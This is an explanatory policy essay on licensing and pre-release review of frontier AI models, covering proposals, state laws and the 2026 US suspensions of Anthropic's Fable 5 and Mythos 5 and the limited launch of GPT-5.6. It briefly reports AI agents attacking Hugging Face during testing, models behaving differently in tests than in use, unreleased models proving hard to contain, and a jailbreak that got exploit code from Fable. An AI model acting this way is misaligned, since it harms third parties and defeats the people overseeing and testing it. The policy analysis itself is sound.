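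#### Harm before anyone applies for approval

A drug that fails its trials usually goes unsold and harms nobody else, but an AI model can cause harm without being released. A thief who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it without the developer's safeguards. A model can also cause harm while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent that attack.

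Each of the three proposals deals with some of these difficulties.

| Difficulty | Anderljung and colleagues | AI Now Institute | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the product | Partly: the government could license the company instead of each model | Mostly, for applications with one clear purpose | Partly: a training run above the threshold is easy to define, but later changes are not |
| Unknown harms | Partly: governments would develop better tests before relying on licences | Only for applications | No: reviewers would still have to judge the evidence |
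| Harm that spreads | Partly: a licence can cover dangers to the public, but only in one country | No | Yes, if enough countries join |
| Harm before release | Yes, with a development licence | Little, beyond better records | Yes, with permission before training and rules on security |

Belfield's plan is the broadest, but it depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. He acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it. None of the proposals solves the problem of unknown harms, which Carpenter and Ezell consider perhaps the most important, because the tests an agency requires may be too poor to reveal those harms.

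Enforcement would be difficult too. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Even drug companies often fail to complete the follow-up studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that their makers had completed only 26 of 85 after five years.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments begin with lighter rules and learn from them, as the United States did with drugs. They also acknowledge that the first serious failure could be hard to recover from. A reasonable compromise would be to set up an advisory agency and develop its tests now, and to specify in law what evidence would give it the power to block releases.

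### What opponents say, and how far they are right

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to a remark by Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, that the Trump administration was considering whether to require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release. The essay argues that drug approval has killed people by delaying good treatments. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after Europe did. The FDA took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure.

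#### Lost benefits

According to the essay, a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months before a better one replaces it. A year-long review would therefore come close to a ban. And because a general model helps with medicine, security and office work, delaying it would hold back all of them.

This is a good argument against a slow review, but it overstates the cost of a quick one. People can keep using the old model while they wait for the new one, so they lose only the improvement. If a new model is worth $10 billion a year more to its users than the one it replaces, a two-month wait costs them about $1.7 billion. That is a lot of money, but little compared with the harm from a serious biological attack. Reviewers could also shorten the wait by starting while the developer is still testing.

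The agency could also approve a model in stages. The essay itself accepts that people who defend computer networks should get early access to powerful new tools. A licence could give them access at once and leave general release for later, so that they wouldn't have to wait for the model to be approved for everyone.

#### Political abuse

An official who can refuse a licence can demand favours in return for granting one. Approval in China already depends partly on what a chatbot says about politics, and an American administration could have similar motives. The Department of Defense, for example, could have used a licence as leverage in its dispute with Anthropic.

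Supporters can reply that a law could limit the agency to considering a few catastrophic harms, require written reasons and a decision by a fixed date, and let developers appeal to a court. These protections would help against a crude refusal, such as one based on the opinions in a model's output, but they would be weaker if the agency cited secret evidence about biological weapons, because few judges would feel able to overrule it. This objection is harder to answer than the one about delay, and it is a good reason to have an independent body decide instead of a department that also buys AI.

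#### Protection for large companies

The essay repeats the common complaint that requiring approval favours large companies over start-ups and university laboratories. The AI Now Institute shares this worry and notes that Microsoft was among those lobbying for a licensing scheme.

The usual reply is that only very rich companies can train a frontier model anyway. If a training run costs $1 billion, a $20 million application adds 2%. A threshold based on computing power would exempt nearly everyone else. But as chips get cheaper, ordinary companies would eventually cross a fixed threshold, so Belfield wants it to rise over time. Small companies that modify somebody else's licensed model would also need an exemption or a much simpler process.

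#### Open models

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and change them. This lets small companies compete and researchers study a model without its maker's permission. A licensing requirement would probably stop some of these releases, because developers of open models can't promise to monitor users or to switch a model off later, which leaves them fewer ways to satisfy the agency.

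That loss is hard to avoid because nobody can recall a published model. The argument for requiring strict proof before release is therefore strongest for open frontier models. It is weak for the many open models well behind the frontier, since blocking a model that adds nothing to what people can already download protects nobody.

#### Free speech

The essay also argues that models produce speech, so requiring a permit to release one would resemble censorship in advance, which American courts rarely allow. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) disagrees and considers approval rules generally constitutional. Much would probably depend on the standard for approval. A standard that bars models from helping people make nerve gas is easier to defend than one that bars misleading answers about politics.

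### What would a developer have to prove?

The demand that a model be "proven safe" means little without a standard, as the essay points out. Engineers who build nuclear plants meet a more practical demand by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose that a developer wants to sell access to a model that knows a lot of biology. Its safety case would have these parts:

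- **A claim with limits.** For example, "Selling access to this model for six months, on our own computers, will not noticeably raise the chance of a biological attack."
- **An argument.** This divides the claim into smaller ones, such as that the model can't give much help with a weapon, or that people who want such help can't get it.
- **Evidence for each smaller claim.** This could include test results, records of attempts to defeat the safeguards, and reviews by outside experts.
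- **Assumptions and warning signs.** The developer might assume that nobody steals the weights, and agree to withdraw the model if somebody finds a reliable way round its filters.

A safety case lets a reviewer see which step of an argument is weakest. It can also make a bad argument look orderly, particularly if its writers look only for evidence that helps them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the method suits a technology that changes this fast. For example, a case that was sound in January may assume that no free tool can remove a model's safeguards, and that assumption may be false by June.

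#### Showing that the model can't do it

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it lacks the dangerous ability. If a model is too weak at biology to help with a weapon, its developer doesn't need to worry much about filters or theft. This is the only argument that works well for an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. The developer still has to consider what the model could do after more training or with better tools.

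Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it once, but they can't show so directly that an ability is absent. When a model fails a test, the testers may have asked in the wrong way or given up too early. Carpenter and Ezell also mention that training may teach an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use.

A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the tests are more likely to catch a real danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could give serious help with a weapon, and that the tests never raise a false alarm.

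| Share of dangerous models the tests catch | Chance that the model is dangerous after it passes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |

Passing the weakest test provides little evidence that a model is safe, so a safety case needs evidence that the tests can detect dangerous abilities, as well as evidence about the model itself. One way to get evidence about the tests is to hide a dangerous ability in a practice model and see whether testers who don't know about it can find it.

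#### Showing that the safeguards work

Once a model may have a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue that people can't use that ability. This requires testing whether filters, monitoring and security hold up against people trying to defeat them, rather than testing the model's knowledge.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, unless the person can open another account. The developer therefore has to show that its safeguards work as a whole, including that its staff respond fast enough.

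A clean test record is limited evidence here too. If testers try 1,000 times to get a dangerous answer and never succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar attempts would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers. Real attackers may also be more inventive than the testers, and so succeed more often.

Few developers seem ready to offer this kind of proof. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for evidence that its safeguards would be sufficient, because its published framework contained no such evidence and described no way to get it. The company also scored 0% for outside checks.

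### How Anthropic took on the burden, and then reduced it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a presumption against the company's own models. Anthropic had to make a positive case that each new model was far enough below the next threshold of dangerous ability. If it couldn't, it had to add the next level of safeguards.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only basic technical training, though it hadn't established that the model had crossed this threshold. In one trial, participants who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

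The missing evidence therefore counted against the model, but Anthropic released it with added safeguards instead of withholding it. These were filters for a narrow set of weapons-related requests and measures that made the weights harder to steal. This is a sensible way to handle doubt when the safeguards are ready and most customers will hardly notice them, but it gives less guidance for a danger that nobody knows how to guard against.

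Anthropic was also free to decide what its own safeguards had to achieve. Eight days before the release, it revised the policy and narrowed the security standard so that its safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. There may have been good practical reasons for the change, but a company that needed an agency's approval couldn't have made it alone.

A larger change came in February 2026, when Version 3 of the policy dropped Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The company argued that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful developers. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do. It also commits the company to regular public reports on the overall risk from its models, with outside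 review in some cases.

Anthropic kept the burden of producing evidence, and arguably made it heavier, but gave up much of the risk of failing to persuade. Readers can criticise a report that makes a weak case, but the policy no longer automatically requires the company to stop.

Anthropic's point about competition is reasonable, because a pause by one developer may do little good if the others continue. It also supports a rule that binds all of them. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) uses the term "frontier-provider sovereignty" for arrangements in which a developer decides what happens through its own thresholds, reports and executives. It accepts that developers know the most about their models and can act before a dangerous ability spreads. This is a good reason to require evidence from developers, but it does little to justify letting them judge that evidence themselves.

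### Laws that ask for disclosure

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose how they manage risks but doesn't require them to get approval before releasing a model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

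Singer and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify". Companies know the most about the risks, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what they say. The law resembles the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommended, and it should give future lawmakers more evidence. But a company whose plan sets a low standard can meet it and release a dangerous model without breaking this law.

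The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, banning developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would at first have judged this for themselves, and the state would have had to show in court that they were wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

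### Proposals that ask for proof

In October 2025, AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and controllably. This puts a very heavy burden on developers, who would have to persuade most of a divided field. The statement doesn't say who would decide whether they had succeeded.

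The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would turn a similar idea into law. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* argues that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI. A precautionary ban must take effect before superintelligence exists, so lawmakers need to define its early signs, and a broad definition will ban useful systems too. Congress has not passed the bill.

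Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more flexible proposal on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

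OpenAI wants a permissive rule for most other AI. Its *AI progress and recommendations* argues that systems about as capable as those available when it was published should face minimal new burdens. The two positions are consistent if somebody can tell when a model moves from one category to the other.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. OpenAI says that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind. But without a checker or a penalty, a careful developer would still have to trust its rivals to follow the rules.

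| Rule or proposal | What the developer has to do | If evidence of safety is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a plan and reports, and report incidents | Release can go ahead |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Release can go ahead |
| October 2025 statement | Wait for scientific consensus and public support | No superintelligence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not build superintelligence or systems with listed traits | The ban stays |
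| Altman and Brockman's limits | Show adequate safeguards before passing each limit | The developer stays below the limit |

#### How would anyone measure the limit?

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier. The score's advantages are that it is a single number and that researchers can forecast it before they train a model, so a developer would know in advance whether it was about to cross the limit.

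Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but he thinks this measure has serious drawbacks as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a modern model's skill at science and programming comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

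oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures. A lower "loss", which is perplexity on another scale, means better prediction, while a higher index means a more capable model.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the rule had forbidden any model with a loss below 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Jared Kaplan also warns that developers could change a model's measured loss by changing their training data or the format of the test. A limit on loss alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

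His objections make a convincing case against using perplexity as the only limit. He would combine several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve. An agency may do best to use a crude measure to decide which models to review, and a fuller safety case to decide whether they pass.

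### Models that never reach the public

All of these rules are weaker than they look if they apply only at release, because a developer can use a powerful model for years without selling it. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, a November Axios article, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. The article drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. Some sources said these models had been hard or even impossible to contain during internal tests, according to Faisal's (2026) summary in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*.

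Unnamed employees say staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to a few customers, or stop training stronger models. Outsiders can't check these accounts, but they are consistent with the attack on Hugging Face.

Keeping a model inside the company prevents the public from misusing it, but the model could still be stolen or escape, and the company could still use it to build a more capable one. The company also gains an ability that nobody else has. Requiring a licence only for release could make these problems worse, since a developer that expected a refusal could keep the model and use it to speed up its own research.

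Some rules now cover models that developers use internally. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that such reports describe what the model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards are in place and who is responsible for them. Some of this would have to go to regulators privately, because a public account of weak safeguards could help an attacker.

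Reports are only useful if somebody can check them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to place independent evaluators in its offices, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside review of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, has already shown both the value and the limits of voluntary access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

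The company has a legitimate concern about revealing its secrets, and a government agency would have to protect them too. But the agency could see all the evidence and act on it without publishing it.

Developers could also need approval earlier, before they let a new model work on the company's own code, run large experiments or act on the internet with little supervision. Until then, staff could study the model on isolated computers, much as O'Keefe would let agencies test systems that they may not yet use. This would slow some research, including safety research, so the requirement should probably apply only to models well beyond those the agency has already reviewed. The safety case would then have to cover what the model could do to its developer's systems, as well as what customers could do with it.

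## How has the United States reviewed frontier models before release?

No American law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model. But in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two new models because of a government order, and OpenAI held one back because the government asked it to. Both events came within weeks of an executive order that set up a voluntary review and, by its own terms, created no licence of any kind.

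### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the order deals mainly with that danger. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

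In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered. If the model would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't specify how long the developer should wait after that before selling the model to everyone, or what should happen if the tests reveal a danger.

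The order's section on frontier models ends with a clause stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an American legal publication, argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement through this order, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it.

But the clause limits only that section. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government. A developer that joined the review therefore had no assurance that officials wouldn't use a different law to block its model.

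Voluntary review is formally less strict than a notice rule, since a developer may release a model without telling anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review will miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

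On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had filters that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide.

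According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The evidence came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

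Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable only kept from attackers what they could get elsewhere.

The administration has defended the decision in more general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government's assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is also part of the department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong.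 Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards may still leave too much risk, but outsiders would need to see the evaluation to judge.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. If that is true, officials had a better reason to order a suspension rather than request one.

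In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked on 18 June when officials had first contacted Anthropic, whether they had asked for a voluntary pause, and what evidence they had shown the company. They also asked whether the department had tested every developer's models against the same standard. This last question matters most for the security argument, because banning one model does little good if rival models can do the same thing.

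Anthropic objected to the standard as well as the evidence. It thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new frontier releases if the government applied the same standard to every company. Blackwelder's demand for proof of no damage has the same problem. The government hasn't said it requires perfection, but it also hasn't published a lower standard that a developer could try to meet.

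The letter reversed the presumption for foreign users. Until 12 June, Anthropic could serve them unless somebody stopped it, but afterwards it needed the government's agreement. One of the regulations behind the letter did put a burden on the government first, by requiring officials to find an "unacceptable risk" that the models would serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. But the ban took effect before officials had shown Anthropic any written evidence, so nobody outside the government could check whether they had met that burden. Anthropic then had to persuade officials to lift the ban without knowing what would satisfy them.

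#### Is using a model an export?

The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or pass to a foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two new steps by the department, which treated an AI model as controlled technology and access to it over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that existing law may not already allow this.

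Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the department's position is hard to justify. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department's best reply is that a foreign company could send a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. But the bureau's rules don't treat potential access alone as a release of a technology. The letter also didn't specify which uses by foreign military intelligence it was meant to prevent.

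On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a federal court to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal powers. Mayer Brown doubts the directive's legality but accepts that the models' reported ability to support attacks gives the security concern a factual basis.

### What changed before access returned?

The less restricted models came back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and let a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. Fable remained unavailable. This sequence makes sense because officials knew who would use Mythos, whereas anyone could have signed up for Fable. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, so the approved organisations couldn't count on keeping their access.

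The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupted more harmless programming work. In addition, Anthropic promised the government:

- earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release;
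- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help in developing a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The filter dealt with the specific complaint, but it can't have improved security much if the technique exposed only what weaker models could also do. The promises will probably matter more. Some of them extend work Anthropic was already doing with the government, but the company made them after losing its two newest products for more than two weeks, so they may not have been entirely voluntary.

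Axios noted that it was unclear exactly how the company had resolved the government's concerns. Without a published condition for lifting the controls, we can't tell how much the filter, the promises or the lawsuit contributed.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it let an attacker do much more than existing tools allow, worked for many kinds of attack, needed little effort to turn into a real attack, and was easy for other people to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because other models could already do the same work.

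A scale like this could provide part of the standard of proof that was missing in June. Somebody would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model and who does the scoring. A developer has a reason to score a jailbreak of its own product low, and a competitor has a reason to score it high.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still unavailable, two White House offices, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

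OpenAI agreed and opened the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). He said publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the strongest version of the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. It was therefore below the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls critical. OpenAI showed the government the model's capabilities and its launch plans before the launch. The government did not publicly identify any finding that made a wider release too dangerous.

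The wait lasted only 12 days from the start of the preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report that on 8 July the administration approved a broad launch by OpenAI. Most people still had GPT-5.5 in the meantime, and the 20 partners lost nothing. The delay was reasonable if the government learned something useful about the model's dangers. OpenAI accepted it as a short-term step but warned that it shouldn't become the normal procedure, partly because it also kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

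OpenAI describes its decision as voluntary, and it apparently received no order, but it made the decision two weeks after the government had shut down its main competitor's best models. In the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the June order. A developer that hears this will probably treat a request as close to a condition of release.

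### The August framework

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the framework were large ones, and that open-source developers had largely been left out. Large companies can therefore prepare for the tests before they finish a model, while a smaller developer may not know whether the review applies to it.

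It is also unclear how the framework treats open models. The executive order defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities and makes no exception for open ones. But its procedure assumes that a developer will release the model to a few partners first, and publishing the weights gives everyone access at once. Developers of open models have good reason to want to read the framework in case it covers them, and an exemption would leave out the releases that nobody can reverse.

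Outside groups have tried to get the framework's text. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued several agencies over the secrecy. The government then produced 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

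The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when the legal site Lawfare ran Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, and a rule against sharing would remove one of the few outside checks on such a model. The framework doesn't appear to have been published by early December.

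#### The September accord and its deadlines

The government has been more open about a separate agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the plan as a continuation of self-regulation. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

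The plan originally had no dates, but the White House published deadlines in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form a team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

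These commitments are also voluntary, and they set no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies will choose and pay their auditors, as with other private certifiers. But a public deadline at least lets outsiders see who has missed it, which they can't do with the August framework.

### Is informal review worse than a licence?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a licensing agency for AI but argues that the present informal review is worse than a formal one. An agency created by Congress would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and let companies appeal. Officials can now restrict a model without doing any of this, and the company can only negotiate with them.

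The EU's tacit approval of real-world AI tests, though it doesn't cover sales, shows what a formal rule can include.

| Procedure | Published criteria | Deadline | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Order 14409 | No, because the tests are classified and the framework is secret | Access for up to 30 days, but no date for a decision | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | None in the order |
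| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | None | The letter cited legal grounds but gave no details of the danger | No published route; a customer sued |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No | None | General security concerns | No formal decision to appeal against |
| EU approval of real-world tests | Yes, in the AI Act | 30 days, after which silence normally means approval | The authority must give its grounds | The authority must explain how to challenge an objection |

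Cato is right about accountability but less convincing on the practical burden. Fable was unavailable for about two and a half weeks and GPT-5.6 waited 12 days, while a formal agency might have taken months to review each and would have reviewed many more models. A developer that cared only about speed might well prefer what happened in June, but nothing would have stopped the same officials from making either company wait a year.

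Cato also concludes that the government will probably punish companies that refuse the voluntary tests. The Fable case is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic hadn't refused. The company says it worked with the government for weeks before the launch to look for holes in Fable's safeguards. The case does show that taking part doesn't protect a developer, which is arguably a bigger problem for the framework because it gives companies less reason to volunteer.

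Think tanks on the right and left agree that a form of licensing now exists. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress, on the left, is most worried about favouritism. It imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or blocking a company while approving a rival in which his family has invested.

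These are hypothetical cases, and the article concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, which makes retaliation plausible, but it also restricted OpenAI, which had no such dispute. Politics, Anthropic's response to Amazon's warning, or timing, since Fable was already on sale, could explain why the two companies fared differently. Written reasons would help distinguish these explanations.

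#### How much of the secrecy is necessary?

Security is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the process secret and for acting fast. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses officials were worried about. An agency that discovers a dangerous jailbreak can't wait for public comments before it acts. Kessler also told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

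But this doesn't justify keeping everything secret. The government could publish the kinds of ability it tests for, the time limits, the name of the official who decides and the conditions for restoring access without revealing any test questions. Developers in the United States can't look up the pass mark, whereas China publishes the pass marks for its review of chatbots, even though its reviewers keep control of the process.

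### A legal power to block releases

Responding to the suspension, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power shortly before the directive. He would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would consider an outside assessment before acting, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

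Forecast International observes that the June decision seems to fit part of this description, since it concerned cyberattacks and followed a warning from researchers outside Anthropic. The resemblance is limited, because Amazon both works with Anthropic and competes with it in AI, and a report from one company isn't the same as an assessment by a body with published methods and no stake in the result. Anthropic has an interest too, because a legal standard would bind its competitors and make its own launches more predictable.

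The proposal would restrict the reasons for blocking a model, but it needs more detail on the burden of justification. For example, if officials learn of a jailbreak that lets anyone use a new model to attack power grids, they should be able to suspend access at once on fairly modest evidence, since the harm could be severe and a few days' delay does little damage. Keeping the model off the market for six months should require stronger evidence.

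A law could therefore let the government suspend access to a model immediately but require it to send the developer written reasons within, say, three days and justify the suspension to a judge within two weeks. The judge could examine classified evidence in private. If officials missed either deadline, the suspension would end. To keep the model suspended for longer, they would have to show that it added substantially to what attackers could already do with other models. The developer would have to produce its test results.

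The Center for American Progress similarly suggests a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. The protections would apply whichever law the government used. This is essential, because a careful new procedure would achieve little if officials could avoid it by sending another export-control letter.
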